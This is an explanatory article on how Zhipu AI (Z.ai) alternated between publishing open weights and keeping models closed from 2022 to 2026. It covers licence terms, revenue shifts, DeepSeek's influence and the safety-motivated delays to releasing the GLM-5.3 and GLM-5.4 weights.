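# How Zhipu AI has moved between open and closed model releases, 2022 to 2026

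## What did Tsinghua and Zhipu release openly in 2022 and 2023, and on what terms?

Zhipu AI, which trades outside China as Z.ai, is a Beijing company that builds the GLM family of large language models. Tsinghua University professor Tang Jie and his colleague Li Juanzi founded it in 2019 as a spin-off of the university's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), with Zhang Peng as chief executive. KEG is a computer science laboratory known for AMiner, a database of academic papers and researchers that Tang created in 2006. The laboratory and the company went on building models together. Since 2022 they have offered some of those models as free downloads and kept others on their own servers.

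### What a download gives the user

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model using its weights and a short program that describes the network. When a developer publishes the weights, called releasing open weights, users can run the model offline, inspect its internals, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), or remove behaviour that the developer trained in.

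"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights". Open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. For AI models, many people also expect the training code and training data to be public. OSAI Index's *GLM*, an entry in a university-run index of model openness, lists no published training data for GLM-4.5, a 2025 model with downloadable weights and a permissive licence. Tsinghua and Zhipu called their 2022 and 2023 models "open-source", but "open weights" describes them better.

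When a developer offers a model only through an API (application programming interface), the weights stay on its own servers or a partner's, and customers' programs send text to the model and get text back. Customers can build products this way, but the developer can screen requests, raise the price, cut off an account or retire the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses almost all of this control. It can stop offering the file and, if the licence allows it, withdraw permission to use it, but it cannot delete the copies that other people hold.

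### GLM-130B

KEG's first large open release was GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters trained on roughly equal amounts of English and Chinese. According to the project history appended to *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the idea came out of a meeting at KEG in December 2021. For months the team could not find computing power, because no organisation wanted to pay for such a big project and then give the result away. Zhipu stepped in on 26 April 2022. It sponsored the 96 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 data-centre chips, on which the model trained from 6 May to 3 July, and sent staff to help test the model and build a demonstration site. GLM-130B was thus a university project funded by a company, and its two lead authors did part of the work as Zhipu interns.

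Tsinghua KEG announced its GLM-130B model on 4 August in the post *GLM-130B* (2022). The model performed about as well as GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model the team used for comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it answered 44.8% of questions correctly, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3.

At first the download was of little use to anyone without a data-centre server. The team had stored each of the 130 billion weights as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so the weights filled 260 gigabytes. The simplest way to run the model is to fit all the weights into the memory of the graphics chips (GPUs). Eight A100s with 40 gigabytes each could hold them, and the team had chosen the model's size for that reason. Eight V100s, an older data-centre chip with 32 gigabytes each, fell just short and had to leave some of the weights in the server's main memory, a technique called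 offloading. Most university groups had neither an eight-A100 server nor an eight-V100 one.

On 24 August, the team published a compressed version of the model, according to zai-org's *GLM-130B*, the project's GitHub page. The compression method, quantization, rounds every weight to one of a small number of levels. Using four bits per weight (INT4) allows 16 levels and reduces the memory needed to about 70 gigabytes. That fits within the 96 gigabytes of four RTX 3090s, which Nvidia sold to gamers.

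Rounding this coarse usually damages a model. When a layer's weights spread over a wide range, 16 levels leave big gaps and the rounding errors grow. Zeng and colleagues explain that this ruined the 4-bit version of BLOOM, another open model of similar size, but that GLM-130B's weights sat in a narrower band. The team also left the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it reads, at 16 bits. GLM-130B's MMLU score barely changed (44.75 before, 44.80 after), and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 80.2% to 79.5%. The main drawback was speed. Four RTX 3090s took about 8 seconds to write 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), while eight A100s took 4.3 seconds.

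Compression let a laboratory build a suitable machine from off-the-shelf graphics cards or rent one cheaply, so it affected who could use the weights as much as the licence did. For people with a single RTX 3090, the team worked on offloading, which swaps weights between main memory and the card while the model runs.

### Why the team published the weights

The paper gives several reasons. GPT-3 was unavailable to most people and worked mainly in English, so KEG wanted a bilingual model that could run on one server and that, as the project history puts it, "anyone, anywhere can download". With the weights, researchers can trace what happens inside a model and test fixes, while a paid API shows them only its outputs. Zeng and colleagues had applied for access to OPT-175B, Meta's model of similar size, but after months without approval they had to copy its scores from Meta's paper.

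"GLM-130B: An Open Bilingual Pre-trained Model" argues, in its discussion of broader impact, that small companies could avoid API fees by running the model on their own hardware, and could fine-tune it on the customer-service records they had already collected. But the licence that came with the weights forbade this commercial use.

The same discussion covers misuse briefly. The team named telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and personal harassment as possible uses of a text generator, then argued that wide access makes for better defences. They reasoned that only governments and large corporations could afford to train such models, that nothing guaranteed they would behave well, and that outsiders could not develop ways to detect machine-written text or fake news without a model to study. The team wrote that it did not "anticipate any hazardous outputs".

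The paper makes a reasonable case for research access but offers little evidence on harm. The team tested GLM-130B for social bias, toxic language and skill at recognising hate speech, all in English. None of those tests measures how much the model would help a fraudster. The paper also doesn't address the fact that nobody can recall published weights. The omission may have mattered little for a model that got more than half of an exam's questions wrong, but the same argument for access would apply equally to a far more capable system.

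### The 6B chat models

GLM-130B could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. That became a serious shortcoming when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Tsinghua and Zhipu responded on 14 March 2023 with a model in two sizes, and published the weights of the smaller one.

ChatGLM-6B has 6.2 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GLM-130B. The team trained it on about a trillion tokens of Chinese and English, then tuned it for conversation, partly with human ratings of its answers. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 6 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it can run on an ordinary gaming computer without the four cards or weight swapping that GLM-130B required.

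ChatGLM2-6B followed on 25 June. According to its model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which duzx16 revised that July in *Update README*, it answers 42% faster than the first version, and the longest conversation that fits in 6 gigabytes of memory grew from about 1,000 tokens to about 8,000. ChatGLM3-6B came in late October. According to the model card *ChatGLM3-6B*, it can call outside software tools and run code, and its hardware requirements are as low as its predecessors'. This time the team also published the base model, without the conversational tuning, and a variant for long documents.

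The models were widely used, although the figures come from the developers and need some care. Tang's conference slides, *ChatGLM* (2023), count research-use requests for GLM-130B from about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries between August 2022 and March 2023. The small models reached far more people. Longport's *Big Model "Android Moment"* (2023) reported that by mid-July 2023 ChatGLM-6B had passed 3 million downloads on Hugging Face and ChatGLM2-6B, less than three weeks old, had passed 1.2 million. Tang's slides, from late 2023, put ChatGLM-6B above 10 million downloads and 50,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks), with more than 600 open-source applications built on ChatGLM. A later slide lists 35,471 stars for the group's most-starred project, so the 50,000 probably combines several ChatGLM versions. Download figures also count the same user more than once.

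### What the licences allowed

The GLM-130B code was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. The weights had a separate licence, the GLM-130B Model Team's *The GLM-130B License*, which granted a free, worldwide but revocable right to use them "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It forbade commercial, military and illegal uses, as well as any act that might undermine China's national security and national unity, harm the public interest or infringe people's rights. It also required disputes to go to a court in Beijing's Haidian district.

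ChatGLM-6B was first released under the same restrictions. THUDM (2023), the Tsinghua group's account on Hugging Face, lists three versions of the model's licence file, dated 13 March, 24 May and 8 July. The May version, ChatGLM-6B Model Team's *Update model license*, added a Chinese translation and kept the ban on commercial use. The July version, duzx16's *Update license*, removed both the words "non-commercial research" and the ban, and stated that the new terms did not cover ChatGLM2-6B or later models. Six days later, on 14 July, duzx16's *Update MODEL_LICENSE* relaxed ChatGLM2-6B's licence in the same way.

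| Weights | Date of terms | Permitted use | Application or registration | Forbidden purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 2022 | Non-commercial research | Request to the team | Commercial, military, illegal |
| ChatGLM-6B | 13 March 2023 | Non-commercial research | None in the licence | Commercial, military, illegal |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 July 2023 | Research and commercial | Questionnaire for commercial users | Military, illegal |
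| ChatGLM2-6B | 25 June 2023 | Non-commercial research | None in the licence | Commercial, military, illegal |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 14 July 2023 | Research and commercial | Questionnaire for commercial users | Military, illegal |

Every version of the license kept the word "revocable" and the clause on national security and the public interest. ChatGLM3-6B's terms still allowed academic users to use the weights freely and required commercial users to register.

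The questionnaire does not appear in the revised licence files. It comes from the model cards, such as the ChatGLM-6B card that duzx16 updated in *Update README*, and from a public announcement on 14 July in which Zhipu and KEG said that companies had to register and obtain authorisation. A company that read only the licence could have concluded that it needed no approval. The address for licensing questions also changed from a Google Groups mailbox to one at Zhipu, which suggests that Zhipu had taken over the commercial side.

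Zhipu and KEG said they were opening the models to support China's open-source ecosystem. Longport reported the move alongside news from the previous day that Meta was preparing a commercial version of its open model, LLaMA. Competition with Meta may well have played a part, but that report cannot have prompted the change, because ChatGLM-6B's licence had already dropped its ban on commercial use on 8 July.

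In April 2023, a small firm could download the ChatGLM-6B weights and build a prototype customer-service assistant on a gaming graphics card within a day, but the licence did not allow it to sell the result. From mid-July, once it had filled in the questionnaire and received authorisation, the firm could fine-tune the model on its own support records and charge customers for the service without paying Zhipu, though it could not supply a military customer.

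Even then, the firm faced some risk. The licence was non-transferable and non-sublicensable, so running the assistant on its own servers was safer than handing the weights to a client. Zhipu could also revoke the permission, which would have left the firm with a working copy it had no right to use, and the licence disclaimed liability for any commercial loss. The MIT licence, which Zhipu adopted for its flagships in 2025, has no registration step and no list of forbidden uses.

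### The models that stayed on Zhipu's servers

The team developed ChatGLM-130B, the larger of the two chat models from March 2023, from GLM-130B and kept its weights private. In a revised model card, *ChatGLM-6B*, Sengxian wrote that the larger model was in closed testing at chatglm.cn. Dong (2023) listed it as a beta in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, a KEG talk from May. Tang later described it in slides as "not open-sourced, but available through API".

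Anyone with approval and the hardware could study GLM-130B. Zhipu mainly held back the later training that had turned the model into a usable assistant. Without that training, GLM-130B needed carefully engineered prompts to answer some requests satisfactorily. Tang's slides give the example of asking it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old.

Zhipu sold API access to its hosted models in three grades, ChatGLM-Pro, ChatGLM and ChatGLM-Lite. Pro cost five times as much per token as Lite. The free 6B models shared the ChatGLM name, and the model card for ChatGLM3-6B directed readers to chatglm.cn to try the larger version. So although Zhipu was best known in 2023 for its free models, its most capable chat model was already closed.

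## Why did Zhipu keep its best model closed in 2024 and open it again in 2025?

In 2024, as with ChatGLM, Zhipu let anyone download a small model and kept a much stronger one on its own servers. It launched the stronger model, GLM-4, on 16 January at its first developer conference. GLM-4 could take in 128,000 tokens, about 300 pages of text, and Zhipu claimed that it nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Maginative's *Zhipu AI Unveils Next-Gen Foundation Model GLM-4*. Developers could use it only through Zhipu's API. An upgrade, GLM-4-Plus, followed in August on the same terms. An online company profile, *Zhipu AI*, puts GLM-4-Plus close to or ahead of GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, on several tests.

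Zhipu published the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model, GLM-4-9B, on 5 June. Team GLM wrote in a technical report that month that the last stages of its training used the same methods and data as the May version of GLM-4. GLM-4-9B scored 74.7% on the MMLU exam, well above the 61.4% of ChatGLM3-6B's base model, but below GLM-4's 83.3% and GPT-4's 86.4%. The models Zhipu let people download were improving each year, but its best model was still closed.

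### Why GLM-4 stayed closed

Zhipu does not appear to have given a public reason at the time. The introduction to the technical report lists which models are on the API and which are free to download, but does not explain the split. *Zhipu GLM*, chief executive Zhang Peng's abstract for a 2024 conference talk, describes what GLM-4 can do but gives no reason either.

The closest thing to an explanation came from Zixuan Li, Zhipu's director of product and generative AI strategy, in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk on 29 October 2025. The episode is called *The Z.ai Playbook*, and The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* carries the transcript. Li confirmed that the 2024 flagship was closed and said the company used to neglect its standing abroad because it thought it had to sell its products and APIs directly to Chinese enterprises. In an earlier interview with the podcast Manifold,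 he said that when he joined in 2024, Zhipu had no overseas business and about half its models were proprietary. That ruled out working with the American companies that host or test other developers' models.

Zhipu's accounts suggest that its on-premises business was a stronger motive than the API for keeping its best model closed. In 2024 its cloud business, which includes the API, brought in 48.5 million yuan, or 15.5% of revenue, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). Nearly all the rest came from on-premises deployment, in which a customer pays for a licence and Zhipu's staff install the model on the customer's own machines. Banks, state companies and others that cannot send data outside buy AI this way. A company that earns most of its revenue from such licences has an obvious reason not to release its best model for free. This is an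 inference from the revenue figures, and Zhipu has not given it as a reason.

Zhipu's plan to sell access to its models fits a closed flagship but cannot alone explain the closure, because Zhipu kept the plan after it started publishing its flagships again. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang said that Zhipu was already working out how to make money from large models around 2020 or 2021. It settled on "model as a service", selling access to a model that customers build into their products.

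### The return to open weights

Zhipu began returning to open releases on 14 April 2025, when it published a family of models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. The family included GLM-4-32B, for conversation and coding, and GLM-Z1-32B, which works through a problem at length before answering. The project page, *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), compares GLM-4-32B with much larger models. GLM-4-32B scored 87.6 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, against 84.3 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about twenty times its size. The page directed anyone who wanted a commercial service to Zhipu's paid platform, and GLM-4-Plus stayed closed.

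Zhipu opened its flagship in late July with GLM-4.5, a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The "active" parameters in the table below are those used for a single token. Their number largely determines how much computing each answer takes, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Weights | Licence |
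|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 16 January 2024 | Undisclosed | Withheld | None (API terms) |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 June 2024 | 9 billion | Published | Zhipu's own |
| GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | Undisclosed | Withheld | None (API terms) |
| GLM-4-32B, GLM-Z1-32B | 14 April 2025 | 32 billion | Published | MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion active) | Published | MIT |
| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | 106 billion | Published | MIT |
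| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion active) | Published | MIT |

GLM-5.1 followed in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, both with weights published under the MIT licence. GLM-5.2 can take in up to a million tokens at once and ranks among the world's top open-source models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026).

The new licence mattered as much as the new model. Unlike the 2023 terms, the MIT licence lets companies anywhere compete with Zhipu by selling access to GLM-4.5 without registering first.

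### What changed in early 2025

Two events in January 2025 could have prompted the change. In the middle of the month, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, saying that the company's work helped to modernise China's military. Suppliers now need a licence to send Zhipu American technology, including Nvidia's data-centre chips. On 20 January, DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, released the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence. R1 roughly matched the best reasoning model that OpenAI then sold.

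There is good evidence that DeepSeek influenced Zhipu's return to open releases. Li told ChinaTalk that R1 made Zhipu realise a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money "through API or other stuff". He said "you need to expand the cake" before taking a bite of it. The timing also fits, as Zhipu published its 32-billion-parameter models twelve weeks after R1. It used the same licence and benchmarked the models against R1. Zhang saw R1 more as a feat of engineering and cost-cutting than as a new method, but he also said that DeepSeek's decision to give the technology away had a "huge impact on the market".

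Li runs the API and the overseas business, and he was explaining the decision afterwards to an American audience, so he had reason to make it sound planned. He also said the company wanted to contribute to research, and called this the top priority. That motive is probably sincere, since the company grew out of a university laboratory, but it does not explain the timing, because the company's ties to the laboratory were just as strong in 2024, when it kept GLM-4 closed.

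DeepSeek may also have changed the on-premises market, where Zhipu earned most of its money. Li described Chinese companies that refuse to send data to outside servers and want a model on their own chips. He said these customers ask for DeepSeek, which any contractor can install because the weights are free. If he is right, withholding GLM's weights no longer protected Zhipu's on-premises licences, because customers had a good free alternative. Li did not draw that conclusion himself, and on-premises revenue doubled in 2025, so any damage was not immediate.

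The Entity List is a weaker explanation. The listing restricts what Zhipu can buy, but does not stop Americans from using its models. It may have made American companies more nervous about dealing with Zhipu directly, which would make downloadable weights more useful. But when Li explained why these companies avoid Zhipu's API, he talked about Chinese companies in general and about customers who want their data stored in the United States. The listing may also have encouraged openness indirectly, by limiting Zhipu's access to chips. Li told Manifold that open publication matters in China because it helps laboratories train more efficiently, and that GLM-4.5 borrowed a good deal from DeepSeek's published architecture. Still, Zhipu could have borrowed from DeepSeek without publishing anything itself.

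*China's Zhipu Debuts GLM-4.5* (zhangxinyue, 2025), published on the news site TMTPost, reported that the launch began what the company called its "Year of Open Source", with more open models to follow. The slogan shows that GLM-4.5 was part of a programme of open releases, but doesn't explain why Zhipu began it.

### Foreign developers and the stock market

Open weights gave Zhipu a way into the American market that its API did not. An American company that will not send its code to a Chinese firm can run GLM on its own chips or rent it from an American host such as Fireworks. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who co-hosted the ChinaTalk interview, said his employer would not let him sign up for an API like Zhipu's, though he uses several Chinese models in his own training work. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) argues more generally that free downloads have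 helped Chinese developers catch up in adoption, though their models usually trail the best American ones.

Recognition abroad also helped sales at home. Chinese technology media follow what well-known Americans write about AI, Li said, and Chinese enterprises now look at a supplier's global reputation before they buy. Zhipu was much less well known abroad than DeepSeek. In October 2025 its account on X had about 20,000 followers, while DeepSeek's had about a million.

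The Hong Kong listing came too late to have prompted Zhipu's return to open releases. Zhipu filed its plans on 30 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing* (2025), five months after GLM-4.5. The prospect of a listing could have played a part, since TMTPost was already reporting in July that the company was moving towards a domestic one. Openness certainly gave Zhipu something to tell investors, because its results for 2025 cited an open-source ranking that it could not have entered with a closed flagship. In those results, Knowledge Atlas, as the listed company was then called in English, said it had consistently ranked first in the world among open-source developers and that its lead gave it "core pricing power".

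Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20. They peaked at HK$2,980 on 26 June, soon after GLM-5.2 came out, and had fallen to HK$740 by 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). In the six months after the listing, Zhipu still published the weights of GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2.

### How Zhipu earns money from free weights

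Zhipu earns nothing when a company downloads the GLM-4.5 weights and runs them on its own servers, or pays an American host to run them. Its income comes from customers who could go elsewhere but choose to pay Zhipu. Li guessed in 2025 that Zhipu captured perhaps 5% or 10% of all the business done with GLM models.

Some customers pay by the token through the API. At launch, GLM-4.5 cost as little as 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, about a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude. Li said customers often ask what the paid version offers that the free one lacks. He answered that it offers faster output, web search and connections to other software, all of which depend on engineering around the model.

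Others subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan, which lets programmers use GLM inside coding tools for a fixed fee. Li estimated that a single request in such a tool can use a million tokens. At the lowest launch price that costs about 0.8 yuan, so 200 such requests in a day would cost 160 yuan. Subscribers don't have to worry about such bills, and Li said that subscriptions make customers less likely to leave. He hoped to win over about 5% of the people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Americans already brought in half of Zhipu's overseas revenue because they bought the more expensive plans, although India had more users.

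Large organisations can still pay Zhipu to install and adapt a model on their premises. This work was most of Zhipu's business until 2026, when it shrank to a small part. The table combines CnTechPost's figures with those in Z.AI Co.'s *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Period | Total revenue (million yuan) | Cloud, including API | On-premises |
|---|---|---|---|
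| 2024 | 312 | 48 (15.5%) | 264 (84.5%) |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 29 (15.2%) | 162 (84.8%) |
| All of 2025 | 724 | 190 (26.3%) | 534 (73.7%) |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 825 (86.5%) | 129 (13.5%) |

In the second half of 2025, after GLM-4.5 came out, Zhipu's cloud revenue rose to about 161 million yuan from 29 million in the first half, and its on-premises revenue more than doubled to about 372 million. These second-half figures are the full-year totals minus the first half. Free weights did not stop either business from growing, but they may not have caused the growth. The models were also getting much better, and a closed GLM-5 that wrote good code would have found paying customers too. The interim results cite an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Zhipu's flagships rose from 32 with GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to 60 with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

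On-premises revenue fell 20.5% year on year in the first half of 2026. Zhipu says it chose to scale back licensing and became more selective about projects. Another possible cause is that customers installed the free weights themselves or hired a cheaper contractor to do it. The published figures don't show how much of the fall, if any, came from each.

The new business is larger but less profitable per yuan of sales. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the service, fell from 50% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 26% a year later, but the API's gross margin rose from about zero to 24.6%. The company spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, and lost almost as much.

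Zhipu raised its API and Coding Plan prices as demand grew, including when it launched GLM-5.1 in April. By the end of August 2026, its average API price had risen by about 101% since the start of the year, while the number of tokens it processed had grown more than fortyfold. Raising prices was easy because Zhipu had more customers than it could serve for much of the year. Any host can use the free weights to undercut Zhipu, but hosts also have to pay for chips.

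### More demand than Zhipu could serve

The shortage began with the release of GLM-5 in February 2026. Lü Qian's *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元* (2026), a report by the financial news outlet Yicai, says managers told investors in September that demand rose tenfold after the release and used up almost all of Zhipu's spare computing power within the week. Zhipu had to limit sales of the Coding Plan, its main product, at one point to 500 places a day, and did not fully reopen them until late July or early August.

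GLM-5.2 brought another surge in demand in June, this time from abroad. That month, a US restriction on foreign access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship, gave developers outside the United States a reason to look for a replacement. GLM-5.2 was an obvious candidate because it was a strong coding model whose weights they could download and keep, whatever a supplier or government later decided. It is unclear how many switched for that reason, since a better model would have attracted new users anyway. Li Jia's *智谱分析师交流会* (2026), an account of the September call, links the rise in overseas demand to the release of GLM-5.2 and does not mention the restriction.

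Zhipu could handle only about 10% of the traffic to its models at that point, according to Li Jia, and outside companies running the free weights served most of the rest. Without those hosts, many of the new users would have had to go to a competitor. But the MIT licence gave Zhipu no claim on what the hosts earned from its models. In September the company said it had signed revenue-sharing agreements with several large cloud providers in China and abroad, and expected the first income from them in October.

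## Why did Zhipu delay the weights of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4?

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 for subscribers and partners but held back the weights for two weeks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted time to test it and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

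Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, while the weights were on hold. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported the release on 27 August. Developers had already been using the model without knowing who made it, because Zhipu had tested it anonymously as "Ox Alpha" on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, and on the coding tool OpenCode. Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3, and its weights have an MIT licence.

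Zhipu announced the GLM-5.3 weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze, and *GLM-5.3* (2026), a listing by the hosting company Featherless, both give the date as 25 August. They may have taken it from the model's Hugging Face page, which Zhipu could have created before making it public. On either date, Zhipu kept to its two-week schedule.

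### Zhipu's stated reason

Zixuan Li, who now heads Z.ai, said that Zhipu had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on its main body of text. GLM-5.3 shares a base model with GLM-5.2, so all its improvement came from post-training.

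Axios reported that Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, although the word "emergent" in the card makes the ability sound like a side effect. The company must have expected some improvement, so it was presumably surprised by how large the improvement was, especially at writing exploits.

Zhipu acknowledged in its launch post that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, which is a good reason to test it first. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the researcher took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

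The delay is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because Zhipu chose the release date before it had finished testing. In its launch announcement, as quoted by noze, Zhipu promised the weights "in two weeks after launch". Two weeks may be enough for a last round of checks, but a company with serious doubts about publishing would probably have left the date open. The model card gives test scores but no findings from the two-week evaluation, and it doesn't specify what result would have made Zhipu keep the weights private.

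Zhipu had already promised to answer that kind of question when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. It is unclear whether Zhipu has published a framework. Without one, outsiders can't check the decision to release GLM-5.3 against a standard that Zhipu set in advance.

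### Who needs Zhipu's permission to use GLM-5.3

Zhipu promoted GLM-5.2 in June as "Pure Open" (quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*) because of its MIT licence. Two months later, it wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. According to noze, the new licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word and lets users run, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model.

Zhipu added one condition to the licence. Companies must pass a Zhipu security review before any commercial use if they run a model-as-a-service business and belong to a group with more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve consecutive months. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how it works. Model-as-a-service means letting others run or fine-tune the model, with real control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The licence exempts products with the model built into a particular feature, and services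 that only relay requests to a model hosted by someone else.

Featherless sells access to GLM-5.3, so it runs a model-as-a-service business. But its revenue is far below $10 billion, so it can host the model without asking Zhipu.

Amazon meets both conditions. It sells access to models from many developers through Bedrock, its cloud division's service for AI models, and its revenue is hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It could not avoid the review by hosting GLM-5.3 through a small subsidiary, because the licence also counts the revenue of affiliated companies. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could fine-tune GLM-5.3 for its own staff without a review, since it would not be selling access to the model.

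It is less clear whether Amazon would need a review if it used GLM-5.3 only to write product descriptions for its shop. Li said the review applies when a company above the threshold wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a model service, which would exempt this use. But according to noze, a company that meets both conditions needs a review before "any commercial use" under the licence. Amazon already runs a model-as-a-service business, so on a strict reading it could need a review even for the product descriptions.

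For most users the licence works like the MIT licence. But noze points out that it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source, because one kind of use requires Zhipu's approval.

### Safety review or bargaining power?

Reviewing large cloud providers could improve safety because they can offer a model to many customers at once. Before a provider starts offering the model, a review would let Zhipu check that the provider screens requests and watches for abuse.

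Safety concerns do not easily explain the revenue threshold. A small host with no screening needs no review, although it may be less able to detect misuse than Amazon, which has large security teams. An attacker who runs the weights privately needs no review either, and a licence is unlikely to deter one. If Zhipu were mainly worried about unsafe hosting, requiring basic safeguards from every host would make more sense.

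The threshold makes more sense as a way to get paid. Amazon could have hosted GLM-5.2 without paying Zhipu, but it needs Zhipu's approval to host GLM-5.3, which gives Zhipu bargaining power. Small hosts would bring in little money, and exempting them helps the model spread.

The revenue-sharing agreements that Zhipu announced in September are consistent with this explanation. A headline dated 6 October, linked from Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), reported that Bedrock had added GLM-5.3 and would share revenue based on usage.

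This doesn't prove that Zhipu made its approval conditional on payment. The licence, as noze describes it, requires a security review and does not mention a fee, and Amazon may have had other reasons to sign, such as technical support or early access to later models. But the commercial motive explains who has to ask permission much better than the safety motive does. Zhipu may well carry out a useful review of Amazon's safeguards and also collect a share of Amazon's sales.

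### GLM-5.4 and its missing weights

Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, again without weights. It is Zhipu's first flagship to use a "Loop Transformer", which passes text through the same group of layers several times. This makes the network deeper without adding parameters, although each pass takes extra computing. Zhipu says the model performs like one with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

At first only GLM Coding Plan subscribers could use GLM-5.4, directly or through a few partner coding tools. Zhipu gave subscribers on its newer plans 50% more usage of the model, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison had to buy a subscription to try it because it was not on the ordinary API. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Zhipu's plan to publish the weights "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening".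 Zhipu gave no date for this, although its August promise had included one.

Zhipu said it would open the API after a security evaluation, and it did so on 2 December. It charged the same price as the previous model, according to IT Home's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). ByteDance's cloud service began selling access the same day, as Yicai's *GLM-5.4正式上线火山方舟* (2026) reported. On 3 December a national supercomputing platform added the model, according to Zhao Guangli's *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网* (2026). The weights had still not appeared by 5 December.

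Opening an API before publishing weights is reasonable because Zhipu keeps control over how customers use an API. The order also benefits Zhipu commercially. ByteDance could host GLM-5.3 from the public files after a review by Zhipu, but it can offer GLM-5.4 only through a deal with Zhipu.

### How long Zhipu sold each model first

The waits before Zhipu published the weights of its recent flagships give some idea of how far safety explains them.

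| Model | First offered or announced | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Unclear | April 2026 | Unclear |
| GLM-5.2 | Week of 8 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 2 to 8 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 days |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Not by 5 December 2026 | At least 12 days |

The GLM-5.2 figure is an estimate. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) says Zhipu announced the model the week before it released the weights. Paid access may have started on a different day from the announcement.

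However, Zhipu had already announced an earlier flagship, GLM-5.2, before publishing its weights, and the Concordia researcher's remark suggests that the company had not publicly given safety as the reason for that gap. If a gap of several days was normal, the safety evaluation may have delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by only about a week, although Li described the full two weeks as extra.

During these gaps, developers can get the model only from Zhipu or its chosen partners, and no independent host can undercut them. This matters most in the first days after a launch, when many programmers try a new model and some subscribe. The advantage was probably small in June, during Zhipu's computing shortage, and larger by mid-August, when the company could serve more of the new customers itself.

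On the other hand, Zhipu published the Flash weights at launch, so it does not hold back every new model to sell access first. Two weeks is also a short delay if Zhipu wanted to protect its sales, whereas in 2024 it kept its flagship closed.

Zhipu sold GLM-5.3 to subscribers during the safety evaluation, but this also doesn't show whether it delayed the weights out of caution or mainly to gain subscribers. Even if Zhipu thought the weights were too dangerous to release, it could still screen subscribers' requests.

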